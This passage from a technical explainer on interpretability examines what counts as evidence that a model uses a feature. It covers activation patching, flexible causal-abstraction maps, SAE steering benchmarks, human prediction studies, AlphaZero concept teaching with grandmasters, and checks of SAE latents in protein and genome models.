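The MLP patch shows that a push along the candidate feature's direction can change the answer, but not that the MLP normally supplies the information. Patching in the residual stream is better where possible, because no earlier layer's contribution at that position can bypass the patch.

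### When the map does the work

A patch along a straight line may miss a concept that lies on a curve. A more flexible intervention could capture it, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that with enough flexibility, a successful patch is no evidence that the model contains the concept.

They study claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. The test works like this:

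1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the order of the two names.
2. Train a reversible map that rewrites the network's activation as a new list of coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, swap the assigned coordinates and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Check whether the network now gives the output that the algorithm would give if its variable had been swapped.

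Interchange accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some map gives 100% interchange accuracy. The proof assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that different inputs give different activations, that for each output, every layer has an activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

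Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. Swapping coordinates often creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can convert this combination into any unused activation, including one that gives the desired answer.

Training finds such maps in practice. On the task with names, flexible maps reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

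Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test mostly informative again, because the test can then fail. But it also assumes that the concept is linear, which is in question for concepts that lie on curves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

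Another restriction is to require the map to work on new inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on inputs outside its training set, and the flexible map failed when the training and test sets used different names. The analyst can also train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights and count only how much better the map does on the original network.

This problem affects SAE latents less, because SAE training doesn't take effects on the output into account. But if the analyst picked the latent from thousands for its large effect, they need to choose the controls by the same search.

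### Steering with a direction the model doesn't use

This can happen, for instance, with coordinate $w$ in the example above. Later layers respond to it, but nothing in the model ever activates it.

A candidate may also produce the behaviour because it overlaps with the direction the model uses. Suppose the model uses direction $g$, and the candidate has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Pushing the activation by 10 along the candidate also moves it by 6 along $g$, which may be enough to produce the behaviour. In principle, even a random direction would work with a large enough push. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, its typical similarity to $g$ is about 0.02, so it would need a push about 48 times as large as one along $g$, and would probably break the model first. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents closely aligned with a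 probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. Successful steering with one of them therefore doesn't show that the model uses that direction rather than a neighbouring one. Overlap may also help explain why Korznikov and colleagues got equally good causal edits from dictionaries held close to random directions.

The strength of the push can also carry the information. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed strength with one that depends on the context. Random directions and single neurons rarely steered the models at a fixed strength, but they could steer them effectively when the strength depended on the context, even though they didn't reliably detect the concepts. In such an experiment, the rule that sets when and how hard to push may matter more than the direction.

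These cases also limit what we can conclude from the crosscoder check described earlier, in which adding selected latents moved a base model's outputs towards the chat model's. The check shows that later layers respond to the latents, but not that the chat model relies on them.

### Use without a visible effect

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because removing it changes nothing. Suppose two components each add 1 to a signal, and a later layer acts whenever the total is at least 1. Removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the output stays the same, but removing both stops the layer from acting. Someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

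The intervention can also trigger compensation. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that some normally inactive components take over when another stops working. GPT-2 has such backup attention heads for the task with names.

To look for compensation, the analyst can remove the candidate together with latents that have similar directions or are active on the same tokens. They can also hold later components at their values from the normal run, so that they can't respond to the change, and measure what the candidate contributes directly. If this direct effect is large but the effect is near zero when later components can respond, something is compensating. The analyst should also run each test on the same number of matched control latents, since removing 20 latents of any kind may do some damage.

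### How SAE steering compares with simpler methods

A candidate feature may affect the output and still be a poor way to control its concept. *AxBench* compares SAE latents with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Each method is used to add a concept to a model's responses to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects the concept, with 0.5 as the score for guessing.

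| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Mean activation with the concept minus mean without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent matched by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Methods that detect a concept well do not always steer the model well. The probe is among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved their detection but did not improve their steering. The researchers attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatic descriptions, which often miss abstract concepts.

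Jørgensen and Hansen tested that explanation. They labelled latents with the tags people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the dose separately for each latent. On several sites, the latents steered about as well as the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the latents, because LoRA's score comes from the benchmark's original concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also did better with the new labels.

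Another of their results is more useful for testing a description. When they removed a filter that kept only latents with a suitable effect on the output, performance fell only modestly, so latents selected for being active on posts about a topic tended to steer the model towards that topic.

Other work found more need for such a filter. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each latent by how well its effect on the output matches the tokens that its direction should promote. Discarding low-scoring latents improved steering more than discarding the same number at random. The study of neighbouring latents found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it. Jørgensen and Hansen may have found less need for a filter because they kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag on each site, and only for common tags. Their results may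 therefore not apply to a typical latent.

None of these rankings directly measures whether the model uses a direction. Prompting ranks first because developers train models to follow prompts, so its score isn't evidence about any particular direction. A latent that steers worse than a difference in means may still be part of what the model uses. But if a direction from a few dozen labelled texts controls a concept much better than a latent does, the claim that the latent is the model's representation of that concept needs some explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage", which is a good reason not to treat the highest steering score as the strongest evidence of use.

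### What should count as evidence of use

The results of the three interventions are most informative together.

| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Matched control directions have as large an effect as the candidate | The push disturbs the model, and the result says little about the concept |
| Adding works, but removing and swapping do nothing | Later layers can respond to the direction, but the model probably doesn't use it here unless other parts compensate |
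| Swapping along the direction works, but the effect mostly disappears without the part that later steps don't read | The patch has opened a route that the model doesn't normally use |
| Removing the candidate does nothing, but removing it with related latents stops the behaviour | Several latents carry the concept |
| All three work at natural strengths, beat both kinds of control, survive without the unread part and leave unrelated behaviour alone | The model uses the direction for this behaviour |

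The last pattern is the one to look for, and it is much more convincing if the analyst predicted the effect in advance. For example, a candidate feature might represent "the writer grants a point and then rejects its importance". If the model uses this feature to predict what comes next, copying its value from such a passage into a matched passage that only grants the point should make a dismissive continuation more likely. The reverse swap should make it less likely. Both effects should appear whether or not the passage contains "admittedly", and in passages that weren't used to choose the latent.

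If the swap only makes the word "however" more likely, the model uses the latent for something, but the latent's description is overstated. If the next few words don't change, the latent might still matter for a different behaviour, such as answering a later question about the writer's attitude. Analysts who claim that the model uses a latent should therefore name the behaviour they tested and the kind of text they used.

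## Testing whether a concept is new to people

A candidate feature can pass every intervention test and still represent a concept people already know. To show that the concept is new to people, researchers have to study people, which they do in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a prediction study, people look at examples and then guess where the feature will be active on new inputs. In a learning study, researchers measure whether seeing the examples enables people to do something they couldn't do before.

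After seeing a few examples, almost anyone could predict when the Golden Gate Bridge latent activates, but they would learn nothing about bridges. People might struggle to predict a latent that represents an unfamiliar concept, but they would also struggle with one that has no consistent meaning.

### Predicting where a latent is active

The usual prediction task comes from research on image models. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants studied reference images for one unit of a network and then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that one new image always had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, which makes the task easier than it would be with random images.

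Participants can also use the reference images to answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a later version of the task, in which participants see some reference images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because the weakly activating references helped them. If those references show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to.

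Earlier research reported 83% accuracy for the first network and 80% for the second. Subtracting each network's own baseline gives gains of 23 and about 26 points, so the second network's gain is larger. Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found a similar baseline when they asked people which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images of what activates the unit, and 60% of the time without them.

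For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images. They trained SAEs on six image models and showed participants nine images that strongly activated a latent, with heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. Let $p$ be the share of the new image's pixels with a lower heat-map value than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a pixel of average value. The score is

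$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a pixel of average activation outranks 70% of the image. A click that outranks 85% of the image scores 0.75, and one that outranks 35% scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks would average 0.40 here. Someone who always clicked on the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding the latent. Giving some participants uninformative examples, as in the control for the older task, would directly measure how people score without that understanding.

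Colin and colleagues analyzed responses from 377 participants in this and a related experiment. The median click score ranged from 0.71 for a model called DINOv2 to 0.86 for one trained on labelled images. In the related experiment, participants described latents in their own words and rated their confidence. Such confidence is poor evidence that people understand a latent, because participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents, even though that model had the lowest click score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

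A good score also doesn't rule out an artifact. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a new seed and recalculated the scores using only latents that had a match in the second SAE. No model's score changed by more than 0.033, so people could predict the unstable latents about as well as the stable ones.

This experiment compares models, and each latent received only one to three clicks on average. Testing a single candidate takes many more answers about its latent. If people are right 60% of the time with uninformative examples and 80% with real ones, about 80 answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though more are needed if each person gives several answers. Such tests are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two latents and predict their activity on ten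 images each. In the text version used in *C²R* (2026), people read documents with the activating words highlighted, summarise the pattern in a sentence and then make predictions for 15 more documents.

Colin and colleagues suggest that some models score badly because they have "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. But a low score could equally mean that the latent is muddled. If people can learn to recognise the pattern with practice, the latent isn't simply muddled.

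### Concept vectors from preferred and rejected moves

The best-known attempt to teach people a model's concepts used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many familiar chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones.

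They didn't use an SAE. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the search ends with one preferred line of play and many that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues took the network's activation after each move of the preferred line, $z_t^{+}$, and after each move of a rejected line, $z_t^{-}$. They then looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t .$$

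$\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, and making it small leaves most entries at zero. As written, $v = 0$ meets every condition, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin. For a plan that prevents something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. After three successive moves, the activations are (3, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 2) on the preferred line, and (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 6) on the rejected line. The first number is always 2 higher on the preferred line, while the second is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. With a margin of 1, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which gives the second number no weight.

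Real activations are much longer, with 16,384 numbers at one layer in the study. A few lines of play give far fewer conditions than that, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if AlphaZero had no single reason for its choice. A vector is interesting only if it also separates preferred from rejected lines in other positions. The paper calls these positions the concept's prototypes.

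To focus the search on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version chose different moves. They also chose two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned more dimensions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 at one layer, 6,771 against 6,544 at the other).

### Teaching a weaker network

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or worked in only one position, so the next step was to find the ones that could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, the procedure was:

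1. Find the latest saved version that chooses the same move as the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes.
2. Split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Measure how often the student and AlphaZero choose the same move on the test set.
5. Repeat the training with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and compare.

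Students improved more on a concept's test positions after training on its prototypes than after training on random positions. The comparison with random positions is needed because a weak player can learn something from almost any position that a strong player has solved. The students hadn't seen the test positions beforehand, so they hadn't simply memorised the answers.

However, training on prototypes also helped students more on random positions. Prototypes may be more useful for training in general, perhaps because they are harder, so the benefit need not come from a shared concept. A stricter control would train students on equally difficult positions from other concepts.

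This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper attributes this to the rule for choosing a student, which requires less than 20% agreement with AlphaZero, so the figure is not the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter was a novelty score. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games through AlphaZero's network. For each set of activations, they found the $k$ most important directions, much as PCA does, and measured how well those directions rebuilt the concept vector. The novelty score is the error with the human-game directions minus the error with the AlphaZero-game directions. For a concept vector of length one, if the human-game directions capture 60% of its squared length and the AlphaZero-game directions capture 70%, the errors are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score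 is 0.1. A concept passed if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The score is weaker evidence about human knowledge than its name suggests. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero, so the human side shows how AlphaZero represents positions that people reach, not what people understand about them. Players may know an idea well but rarely get to use it. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives the directions from those games an advantage. A useful control would be to extract vectors for well-known concepts, such as open files, from AlphaZero's games in the same way and count how many pass. If about 73% of them do, passing is not evidence that a concept is new.

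Failing to find human concepts in a network isn't evidence of new ones either. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested another strong chess model for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best detectors were up to about 85% accurate in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% in a late layer. They conclude that the late layers contain increasingly "alien" representations. But those layers may have discarded information the model no longer needs to choose a move, or stored it in a form the detectors miss.

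Without results from people, the filters show only that some vectors pick out positions from which a weaker network learns quickly, and that these vectors fit AlphaZero's games slightly better than human games. Neither filter involves an intervention, so neither shows that AlphaZero uses the vectors to choose its moves.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different from those given to the others. The test had three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each. In phase 1, the grandmasters looked for the best move in each position. In phase 2, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles randomly between phases 1 and 3 and did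 not tell the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +1 |

The journal's table gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the listed gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Either way, the grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. The design seems unchanged since the preprint, as *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post about the preprint on the chess site Lichess, describes the same phases and number of puzzles. In the journal abstract, Schut and colleagues call the study "preliminary" and a "proof of concept".

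The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because a total gain of 11 puzzles, divided among the 13 concepts in that pattern, can't give one below about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that. But if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Nearly half of the total gain also comes from one grandmaster. The results suggest that the grandmasters improved, but are far from conclusive.

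### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a player might start to look for strange moves in every position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less open to such priming because they already look for unusual ideas routinely.

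The scoring can't separate the two explanations. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so a different move of equal strength would be marked wrong, and a player could get credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for another reason. Every puzzle in the test was an example of one of the concepts, so a player who had become too fond of strange moves would never lose points for it.

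Another objection, raised in the Lichess post, is that the grandmasters may already have had the concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Strong players are familiar with provoking weaknesses, as Schut and colleagues agree, so this player may instead have missed the sacrifice at the end of a long calculation.

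But studying 12 solutions helped the grandmasters with new positions, and it would hardly have made them calculate better, so calculation probably wasn't the whole problem. The solutions could still have taught them where to look. The grandmasters also described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural", which provides some further support for novelty. Schut and colleagues asked them to write down their thoughts in every phase, which could help settle individual cases. For example, a player who described the right plan in phase 1 but rejected it because of a miscalculation already had the concept.

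A better-controlled study wouldn't need more grandmasters:

1. Choose six concepts for each player, with puzzles of similar difficulty.
2. Test the player on all six.
3. Teach three of them, with a different three for each player.
4. Test all six again with new puzzles, mixed with similar-looking positions where the natural move is best.
5. Score each move by how much it weakens the player's position, according to a strong chess program other than AlphaZero.

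If the players had learned specific concepts, they would improve mainly on the three they were taught. If they had only learned to expect surprises, they would improve on all six and make more mistakes in the ordinary positions. Teaching several players the same concept would also help, because in the original study we can't tell whether a player improved because the concept was easy or because the player learns quickly.

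### Checking a feature against the world

In science, researchers can check what a model's features indicate without asking whether people can learn them. Researchers have trained SAEs on several protein and genome models, which process sequences much as language models process text. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 latents of one protein model.

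Descriptions of latents can be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a description that places a pattern at one end of the protein chain when the latent is also active at the other. To catch such errors, its method tests a prediction from each description. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compare latents with more than 20 sources of biological annotation and also check whether the parts of proteins that activate a latent have similar structures.

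Outside researchers have checked one latent from Evo 2, a genome model, in this way. Evo 2's developers associated the latent with prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, ran the latent on every genome in its test set. The latent was active cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in unrelated places. After the researchers grouped the active stretches into predicted prophages, the predictions had an average Matthews correlation of 0.636 with the annotations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680.

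This confirms that the latent often indicates prophages, though less reliably than a reader might expect from its description. Biologists had labelled prophages before anyone trained the model, so the concept isn't new to people. The latent could still lead to new facts. If it were active on an unlabelled stretch of DNA and laboratory work then showed that the stretch was viral, biologists would have found another prophage.

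A known concept can also pass an experimental test. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched a protein model's latents to known features from existing annotations, such as the site where a protein binds ATP. The researchers then looked at mutations whose effects other scientists had measured in the laboratory. Mutations that reduced a latent's activity at more positions did more damage to the protein's function. The SAE wasn't trained on these measurements, so the result is good evidence that the latents track something that matters in real proteins.

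A concept that looks new may already be known to experts. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes an atlas of proteins, built with the help of SAEs, that groups the Fanzor proteins of complex organisms with the TnpB proteins of microbes. Both families cut DNA with an RNA guide, but their sequences are very different. Biologists had already linked the two families, so the grouping is a useful check that the method can find distant relatives, but not a new finding.

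The case that comes closest to a new fact concerns Alzheimer's disease. Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. The interpretability company Goodfire studied how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in blood, and concluded that fragment lengths carry a signal of the disease. To test this, its researchers trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, without using Pleiades. Given one person with the disease and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 78% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 95%. Adding known markers raised this to 84%, with an interval of 66% to 97%. Goodfire reports that the results carried over well to a separate group of people.

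The lower end of the first interval is close to guessing, so the finding needs a much larger trial. If it holds up, people will have learned that fragment length, a concept they already had, helps to detect Alzheimer's from blood. The simple classifier tests this claim about the disease, not whether Pleiades relies on fragment length. Goodfire could be right about the disease even if it is wrong about how the model works, because a mistaken reading of a model can still suggest a good experiment. Researchers would need to intervene on the model to show that it relies on fragment length.

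Fragment length may be a new fact that involves an old concept. The high-low frequency detectors in image classifiers are closer to the reverse, a pattern that researchers hadn't expected but could recognise once they saw it. A claim that people lack a concept needs a learning study, but new measurements can confirm a claim about proteins or patients even if nobody works out what the latent means.
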